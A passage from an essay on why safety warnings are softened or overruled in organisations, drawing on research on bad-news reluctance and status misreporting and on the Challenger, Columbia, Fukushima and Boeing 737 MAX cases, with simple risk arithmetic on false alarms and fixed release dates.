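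Vagueness leaves both the engineer and the person she is warning worse off, under the model's usual assumption that each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from the delay they want. Wolitzky notes that both would prefer the more informative arrangement. But because the engineer wants an extra week, she can't explain the bad cases.

The result depends on the engineer losing nothing by making a claim and the manager being unable to verify it. If she can hand over a test that he can rerun, he no longer has to rely on her word. Comparisons can also be credible when claims about each item alone are not. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which. The buyer has no reason to believe her praise for either, but can believe her about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An engineer with a reputation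 for wanting more time on everything might likewise do better to rank her concerns than to call them all severe.

Real colleagues don't calculate cutoffs, and an engineer who cares about honesty will often state the number. But if the manager doesn't know that she cares about honesty, he may discount her nine weeks as he would anyone else's.

### People soften bad news even when it isn't their fault

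Some of the distortion occurs because people are reluctant to give bad news, even when they have no strategic reason to withhold it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people for a supposed comparison of deodorants. While working, each participant overheard that a man named Glen Lester should call home at once because there was very good, or very bad, news for him. Lester then walked in. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, nine participants gave him the full message straight away when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. The others in the bad-news group were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was.

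*Stay away from bad news!* (Propaganda for Change, 2014), a student project's summary of the experiment, reports that all but one person passed on the message after Lester prompted them, though some still left out that the news was bad. A safety problem could easily reach a launch review in the same way, described as "an open item on the cyber evaluation", with its severity left out until someone asks.

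Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Later experiments disagree about the motive. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found that people who had to give someone a poor test result hesitated only if they believed the other person could see them, which suggests they were trying to look sympathetic. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) had 165 people report a made-up test score to a friend or a stranger. People took longer to begin when the score was low, and they questioned whether the test was valid only in those cases. Similarly, in engineering, a bad evaluation result often reaches the next manager with doubts about the evaluation, while a good result rarely does.

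Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found that fear of distressing a friend predicted students' reluctance to share bad news far better than fear of blame did. The students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 whose answers he analysed, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email.

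The right remedy depends on the messenger's motive. A written form should help people who mind being watched, and an earlier study by Sussman and Sproull found that people delivered bad news more fully and with less distortion by email. It would do less for someone who doesn't want to ruin a colleague's launch. The recipients in these experiments were strangers and friends who had no power over the messenger, and Dibble's students only imagined the conversation, so the findings may not apply to telling a manager who sets the messenger's pay.

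In 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees at a large public utility. According to The Decision Lab, employees distorted information less if they trusted their supervisor and found them supportive, and more if their own responsibilities were unclear. The survey asked about withholding information, passing on only part of it, stressing some points in a summary over others, and actively changing the content. The first three leave every remaining statement true, so a check for false statements would miss them.

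### How accurate are project status reports?

Software projects are a good place to look for softened warnings because managers must report on them regularly and each project's real condition eventually becomes obvious. In *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects*, Jeff Smith and Mark Keil (2003) modeled the decision to report a problem as three steps. A person who knows of the problem judges whether someone ought to report it, then whether that is her responsibility, and only then whether she is willing to do it. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often people stop at each step.

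Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace (2007), in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, asked project managers how often they biased their status reports and by how much. The answers implied that 60% of reports were biased. About 40% of all reports made the project look better than the manager believed it was, and about 20% made it look worse.

A manager's honest view of a project can also be wrong. The researchers combined the survey answers with a model of managers' own errors and estimated that only 10% to 15% of the biased reports were accurate. In those cases, a manager reported a worse status than they believed and happened to cancel out their own mistake. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in candor between high-risk and low-risk projects, so an executive can't assume that managers will be less optimistic in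 their reports when a project is high-risk.

The study looked at one reporter at a time. In a hypothetical chain of three managers who each independently had a 40% chance of making a report more optimistic, only about 22% of reports would reach the top without added optimism. Real managers probably don't act independently. A director who knows that the project manager exaggerates might tone the report down, or might add optimism of his own because everyone else's reports look so good.

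Keil, Smith and two colleagues summarized years of such research for executives in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014). They concluded that executives cannot rely on project staff to report problems accurately, and that personality, work climate and national culture all affect reporting. They also warned that putting a senior executive in charge of a project may increase misreporting. Companies often do this to show that a project matters, but it also means that staff who report problems risk disappointing someone more powerful.

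Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people may well understate their own behaviour. It also concerns schedules and budgets more than safety. The evidence from spaceflight gives little reason to think engineers are more careful when lives are at stake, though they may be.

### One in 100, or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

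NASA completed the programme with two losses in 135 flights, or about one in every 68. Two losses are too few to estimate the true risk precisely, but they are roughly what we would expect from the engineers' figure and would be extremely unlikely if the managers' figure were right.

Feynman offered two possible explanations for the gap between the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Managers may have been trying to reassure the government to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their number, which would mean that they and their engineers had hardly communicated about it. In either case, the managers' figure may never have been a softened version of the engineers' figure. Both numbers existed in the same agency, and apparently nobody's job required them to compare the two. The Decision Lab suggests that the risk was softened at each layer,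 or something like it, though Feynman's appendix does not show this. If five people in a chain each made the risk sound four times smaller, 1 in 100 would become about 1 in 100,000 without anyone telling a very big lie.

### Columbia and structural secrecy

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy covers this kind of failure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to it because safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives. Its evidence is mainly that safety researchers have left and publicly criticised their employers' priorities. This shows disagreement, but not that warnings failed to reach the leaders, since the researchers may have argued with them and lost. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a clearer case, because investigators could trace particular messages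 from one person to the next.

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam the size of a suitcase broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, found that people inside the programme made three separate requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

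Bob Page, who led the group that analysed launch film, made the first request to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, made the second by telephone to Lambert Austin, who ran systems integration for the shuttle at the Johnson Space Center. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer and co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, made the third. On 21 January he emailed Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate, and asked whether NASA could "beg" for help from outside agencies.

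Hale and Austin both called contacts at the Defense Department without going through the formal procedure, and the department began to look into getting images. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team and had authority over the flight, heard that someone was asking for images. She asked several managers whether anyone had a requirement for them, and when none of them knew of one, she had the request cancelled. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, whose engineers wanted the images most. A NASA official then assured the Defense Department that the shuttle was in excellent shape, and wrote that better coordination was needed so that future requests would use official channels.

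Rocha's request failed in a different way. Urgent requests during a mission normally went through the control room's chain to the Mission Management Team, but the debris engineers used their own department's chain, which they knew better. The Board concluded that this made the request look less urgent, so managers took it for something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. Shack relayed the answer that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside images. The engineers understood that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, which was hard without seeing the wing.

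Rocha wrote an email that called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. By then structural secrecy and ordinary silence were reinforcing each other. Ham had received no formal request, so she concluded that the engineers were not very worried, and they assumed from the refusal that she had considered their case.

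Without images, the team had to estimate the damage with Crater, a simple model based on tests with small projectiles. It predicted that the foam would have gone through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result because they knew Crater tended to exaggerate the damage from small fragments. Their whole analysis depended on whether it would also exaggerate the damage from a very large piece of foam.

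One slide in their presentation gave reason for doubt, but its title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which most readers would take as good news. The last main point, after several levels of bullet points, was that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". A smaller line beneath it gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Readers had to do the division themselves to learn that the foam was 640 times larger than what had been tested. The Board printed a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, who noted that it used "significant" or "significantly" five times without defining either word.

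The slide's heading should have announced the uncertainty about Crater, but it appeared in a line at the bottom, and most of the people who decided about the flight did not have the slide in front of them. On 24 January the engineers presented their work to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room, and soon afterwards he summarised it aloud for the Mission Management Team. He said there might be some tile damage but no threat to the safety of the flight, and barely mentioned the uncertainty about Crater.

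Structure explains only part of this. Ham could have telephoned Rocha, and the Board found that managers were already inclined to think foam was harmless, which would have made even a blunt warning harder to get across. But a rule requiring Ham to talk to whoever made a request before cancelling it would have had her speaking with Rocha on the sixth or seventh day of a sixteen-day flight.

Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February, killing its seven crew members. The foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of a different material from the tiles on the slide. When the Board later had foam fired at a similar panel, the foam tore a hole about 16 inches across. At the Board's request, NASA also studied whether it could have saved the crew. It concluded that rushing another shuttle, Atlantis, into orbit to fetch them would have been risky but feasible if managers had understood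 the damage within about a week of launch.

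## Why do decision-makers discount warnings they have heard?

Managers sometimes hear a warning directly from engineers and go ahead anyway. On the evening of 27 January 1986, rocket engineers in Utah told NASA managers by phone that the space shuttle Challenger should not fly in the cold forecast for the next morning. They talked for more than two hours. Challenger still launched, and it broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from people on both sides of the call.

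### The Challenger teleconference

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, kept hot gas from escaping. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Engineers later found jet-black grease between the two rings, a sign that gas had got past the first. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C).

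A NASA manager started the discussion early that afternoon by asking Thiokol whether the cold worried anyone. At 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol told Marshall by telephone that it favoured a delay until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought Thiokol was only raising "questions and issues". Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided against it.

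A second call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber is harder and moves into place more slowly, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might no longer be able to seal. Someone asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

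Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. People at the launch site remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said the quotation was out of context and his point was that Thiokol wanted a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

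Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this. In Utah, Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers.

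At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a rationale for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it. McDonald had refused to sign. He kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him, and told them that if something went wrong he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

The people with final authority heard none of this. Shortly afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas facing the booster recovery ships but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the matter one for his own level, where it had been resolved. Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, said they had not known that Thiokol objected, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center. Once managers have discounted a warning, they may feel they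 have nothing left to pass on.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the *burden of proof*. Weak evidence is enough to delay a flight if those who want to fly must show that it is safe, but not if those who object must show that it is dangerous. In its signed fax, Thiokol called the temperature data "not conclusive" but conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and would take longer to seat. NASA's usual rule put the burden on those who wanted to fly, so this was a case for delay.

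Lund said he realised only days later that the burden of proof had changed. Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail but found none, and no such proof was possible. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had somehow proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held.

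The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony suggests the reversal was less deliberate, and that the company was so used to answering NASA's questions that it continued even when they were the wrong ones. Both accounts may be true. Boisjoly felt that his managers were under heavy pressure to launch, while Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

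Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, did not know where the ice would go when the engines lit. One of its vice-presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". A NASA engineering director did not take this as a refusal, because it didn't sound like the way Rockwell usually said no. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also found that NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. Although the ice did not cause the accident, the episode shows that the burden of proof had shifted for more than one group of engineers, and that cautious wording was no longer enough to stop a launch, as it would have been under the old rule.

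### The flights without damage

Mulloy and Hardy had a reasonable-looking argument against the engineers' case about temperature. The coldest launch left the worst soot, but the warmest flight with damage, at 75°F, had soot too. They argued that if gas got past the first ring on a warm day, cold could hardly be the explanation.

The mistake was to look only at the flights with damage. *Challenger*, by W. H. Cherry, a statistics teacher at the University of Waterloo, reprints the introduction to a 1989 reanalysis by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, and shows their two plots one above the other. The first plot has only the seven damaged flights, which form a rough U, with the most damage at the cold end and some at the warm end. The second adds the undamaged flights and shows that nearly all the warm launches had no damage.

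The Commission had already counted them:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the case, because whoever draws the line between cold and warm has already seen the data. People left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights gave no information about damage. Managers who review only the releases that went wrong make the same mistake, because they can't tell whether the suspected cause was just as common in the releases that went well.

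Dalal and his colleagues then estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The first figure depends on a long extrapolation. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) stresses that all the earlier flights had launched at between 53°F and 81°F, so there were no flight data near 31°F. But Thiokol's engineers had made roughly the same point when they asked not to launch below 53°F.

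### How a defect became normal

Vaughan built her concept of normalisation of deviance from this case. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had been looking for an example of organisational misconduct, and the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". But in the National Archives she found people who followed NASA's procedures closely and believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

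*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) describes a sequence that repeated for years. A booster came back with a sign of danger. Engineers officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. At the next review, its safe return counted as evidence that the risk was acceptable. No single step looked reckless, but each started from a slightly lower standard than the one before.

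Mulloy told the Commission that when he took over the booster project, nobody expected the O-rings to erode. Once erosion appeared, the question became how much a ring could survive. At one stage managers argued that the worst predictable erosion, 0.090 inches, was acceptable because a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches, which made the margin look better, but the rings were still eroding, which their designers had not intended.

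NASA's paperwork changed along with its standards. In July 1985 Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. In December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed, so Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing this one, although the repair was unfinished. When a commissioner asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called that entry a clerical error and said it was why the constraint did not come up when managers reviewed the shuttle's readiness.

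Vaughan's account seems right about the managers, but it fits some of the engineers less well. Robert Ebeling, who managed part of Thiokol's booster work, never came to see the O-ring damage as normal. In October 1985 he began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that people were delaying the O-ring team by every possible means. He thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When asked whether he had told anyone, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

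*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) collected 33 studies from healthcare, oil and gas, rail, aviation, firefighting and other hazardous industries. Common themes were production pressure, workplace culture, a growing tolerance of risk, and the absence of bad consequences. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Doctors and nurses often broke rules for the patient's sake, for example to spare someone discomfort, which makes the habit harder to recognise as a hazard. The review also found that new protective equipment can encourage shortcuts, because people treat it as a solution when it is only a backup.

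This review can't support Barkett and colleagues' claim that it is consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector it covers. Sedlar's team searched for papers that used the concept, so it is unsurprising that they found it in every sector. Most of the papers were conceptual articles or relied on accident reports and case studies. A single person coded them, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The review shows that many specialists find the concept useful for explaining accidents after the fact, but it can't show how often organisations relax a standard without coming to harm, or how often the old standard was too strict.

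### Near misses feel like successes

Experiments give better evidence about the effect of *near misses*, which are events that could have caused harm but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them.

In their first study, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional manager of a spacecraft project who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, and only the outcome differed. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble but good luck saved the mission, and in the third, the luck was bad and the spacecraft was lost. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the unlucky one.

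In a second set of experiments on near misses, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through dangerous weather. Everyone received the same data on the chance of failure, but Dillon and Tinsley also gave some participants a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often. They seemed to judge failure about as likely as the others did, but felt less worried about it. If experienced managers react the same way, showing them the failure rate again won't help much, because they already accept it.

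Past success justifies some reassurance, but 24 safe flights are weak evidence of safety. If every launch had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 29% chance of completing all 24 safely. A near miss should also count for less than a clean success, since it reveals a way for the system to fail. NASA engineers seem to have reported fewer such signs as the safe flights added up. A later study by Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues, described in Sedlar's review, found that anomaly reports fell over time before both shuttle disasters. The researchers thought it more likely that people had stopped considering the anomalies worth reporting than that NASA had fixed them.

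### Power and advice

Having power may make decision-makers more likely to dismiss warnings. Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison, Naomi Rothman and Jack Soll published four studies of power and advice-taking in 2011. In one, professionals who reported having more power at work took less advice, according to their co-workers. In two experiments, the researchers made some people feel powerful before an estimation task. Those people gave less weight to advice, apparently because they were more confident, and in the last experiment their final answers were also less accurate.

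Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick reported in 2012 that people who felt they had little or ordinary power gave more weight to an expert's advice than to a novice's, while people who felt powerful discounted both about equally. This is worrying for safety because executives should ignore poor advice but listen to experts. The effect shrank when the researchers led powerful participants to feel that they and their advisers were cooperating.

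These experiments suggest that someone more senior, who has more authority to act on a warning, may also be less inclined to listen to it. They are limited evidence about executives, though, because participants felt powerful for only half an hour in a laboratory and were guessing quantities rather than deciding on a launch. Executives may also have earned some of their confidence.

### TEPCO and the 15.7-metre wave

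In 2008, three years before the disaster at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the company had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The estimate came from a TEPCO subsidiary, which had modelled a large tsunami-producing earthquake off Fukushima. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast, with a chance within 30 years of about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

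In June 2008, TEPCO's engineers presented the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and told him that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose methods the industry used, to study the matter first. One of the engineers, Makoto Takao, later testified that he had expected the company to go ahead with protective work and felt the strength go out of him. Masao Yoshida, who ran the plant during the accident, was then a manager at headquarters and also knew the estimate. He mentioned at a February 2009 meeting attended by the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the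 site to a height of up to about 15 metres, and three reactors melted down.

Muto had some reason to doubt the estimate. History recorded no such earthquake off Fukushima, seismologists disagreed about the government panel's conclusion, and the industry's standard method did not require TEPCO to assume one. He asked for more research rather than rejecting the estimate, as careful managers often do. But the plant kept running without interim protection against the larger wave, which left the burden of proof on the people who had made the estimate.

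Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this was culpable. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of Katsumata, Muto and another executive, Ichiro Takekuro, for professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It considered shutting down the plant the only sure way to have avoided the accident, and ruled that the government panel's assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to do so. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court made them final for Muto and Takekuro in March 2025. Katsumata had died the previous year.

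In a separate suit by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ruled the other way in 2022. It considered the assessment credible enough to act on, thought waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the disaster, and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025, again because it did not think the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami. The judges had much the same facts and differed mainly on how well established a danger must be before a company has to act on it, which was also the issue at TEPCO in 2008.

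### Most objections are false alarms

A manager who has overruled engineers can fairly reply that they object all the time, that most of what they fear never happens, and that investigators find the one objection that came true and forget the rest. The argument deserves some arithmetic. Suppose that 2% of a company's releases have a serious defect, and that engineers object to 80% of the defective releases and 20% of the sound ones. In 1,000 releases we would expect:

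| | Engineers object | Nobody objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defect | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 objections concern a real defect, so an objection has a 7.5% chance of identifying a serious problem. Most of the objections are mistaken even though the engineers in this example are quite good at their jobs, because sound releases are much more common than defective ones.

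If a delay would find and fix any defect, it pays when

0.075 × cost of the harm > cost of the delay

which means that the harm must cost more than about 13 times as much as the delay. A manager who overrules engineers about a fault that would cost five times as much as waiting is making the right decision, and on about one occasion in 13 it will turn out badly. If a delay would catch only half of the defects, the harm has to be more than 26 times as costly.

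People who judge such a decision afterwards tend to be unfair to the manager because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who were given the same facts but also told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. We should be cautious about judging the Challenger and TEPCO managers for the same reason.

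Still, the false-alarm argument works when the possible harm is moderate, but the cases in this section involved deaths or the evacuation of whole towns. For Challenger, Dalal and his colleagues estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut the chance of catastrophe by about 11 percentage points. If they were right, waiting made sense as long as losing the crew and the shuttle was more than about nine times as bad as a delay. Nobody on the call had those percentages, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would have justified launching. Thiokol's recommendation was also unusual, since by Lund's account the company normally came to these meetings to argue that it was ready.

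TEPCO's case is closer. Given the panel's estimate of a 6% chance over 30 years, a sea wall was worth building if the accident would cost more than about 17 times as much as the wall. The damages the district court set in 2022 were well over 100 times the wall's likely cost, so even an executive who gave the panel only a one in four chance of being right should have wanted some protection. However, a wall begun in July 2008 would not have been finished by March 2011, and it might not have stopped a tsunami from a much larger earthquake than the one in the model. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against TEPCO's failure to take cheaper measures in the meantime than against its failure to build the wall.

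A manager can also seek a second opinion before choosing whether to launch or delay. Suppose one engineer objects, and she asks another who is equally reliable and judges independently, which might take a day. The second engineer would back about a quarter of objections. If he objects too, the chance of a serious defect rises from 7.5% to about 25%, and delay is the better choice if the defect would do at least four times as much harm as waiting. If he doesn't, the chance falls back to 2%. A second opinion helps less if both engineers rely on the same flawed data, as did everyone who looked only at the damaged O-rings.

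The 20% false-alarm rate isn't fixed either, and it can change without a manager noticing. Suppose that engineers see their objections overruled and begin to raise only half as many, about sound and defective releases alike. The manager now hears 106 objections instead of 212, but each still means a 7.5% chance of a defect, so she has no reason to think that anything has changed. Yet the number of seriously defective releases that go out without any objection has risen from 4 in every 1,000 releases to 12.

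## Why are release dates fixed before the constraints are known?

Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch only the evening before, because the forecast that worried them was new. By then the shuttle was on the pad and NASA had set a launch time. Companies also often set a product's release date before they know the constraints. Executives base the date on what competitors are doing, what customers want and what investors expect, most of which they know at the start. They find out whether the product is safe and lawful mainly by testing it, which they can't do until it has been built.

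Setting a release date early is useful because customers need time to train staff and arrange funding, testers need time to book outside experts, and projects without deadlines tend to drift. This becomes a problem when a company promises the date to outsiders without saying that it depends on the test results.

### What a promise does to a warning

As in the earlier arithmetic on false alarms, a delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious defect exceeds the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the harm. Suppose a defect would do $200 million of harm, and a delay to fix it costs $10 million while the date is still private. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of a defect is above 5%. Once the company announces the date, a delay also means refunds, a lower share price and embarrassment for the chief executive. If these raise its cost to $40 million, the chance has to be above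 20%. An engineer who estimates the chance at 10% could therefore justify a delay before the announcement but not after it, on the same evidence.

The manager who overrules her may be weighing the costs correctly. If anyone made a mistake, it was whoever made the promise before the testing. But the manager may also count only the harm that the company would bear. In that case, if half the harm would fall on other people, his threshold doubles again, to 40%.

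A fixed date also leaves less time to find problems when development runs late, because testing comes near the end. Suppose one product in five has a serious defect, which testers take two weeks on average to find but could find on any day. If a product has the defect, their chance of finding it within *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−t/2).

| Testing time | Chance of finding a defect that is there | Chance of a defect after a clean result |
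|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 39% | 13% |
| 2 weeks | 63% | 8% |
| 4 weeks | 86% | 3% |
| 8 weeks | 98% | 0.5% |

A clean result after one week of testing leaves about four times as much risk as a clean result after four weeks, but testers report "no serious problems found" in both cases. Real defects appear less regularly, since some turn up within an hour and others only after millions of people have used the product. A short schedule also leaves little time to fix the problems testers find.

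### The Boeing 737 MAX

In January 2011 the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, James Albaugh, told employees that he saw little business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft instead. Its European rival Airbus had just launched the A320neo, whose engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. That spring, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the airline's head reportedly telephoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, and five airlines had committed to buying 496 of them. One analyst put the development cost at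 about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

In December 2011 Boeing made a more specific promise in its contract with Southwest Airlines: it would take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest eventually had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The FAA did not make even a provisional ruling on training until August 2016. For more than four years, Boeing's engineers worked on an aircraft whose sale price depended on what they and the FAA would conclude about it.

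The new engines were larger and sat differently on the aircraft, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

Boeing recognised early that MCAS might lead the FAA to require simulator training. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. It is unclear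 whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Several people at Boeing raised relevant questions during these years:

| When | What someone found or asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no sign that it told the FAA |
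| February 2013 | An engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading as a check on the measured one | Managers refused because of the cost and the risk to the training goal |
| December 2015 | An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted them |
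| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot might end up fighting the system |

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond. He relied on engineers who did not report to him. False sensor readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

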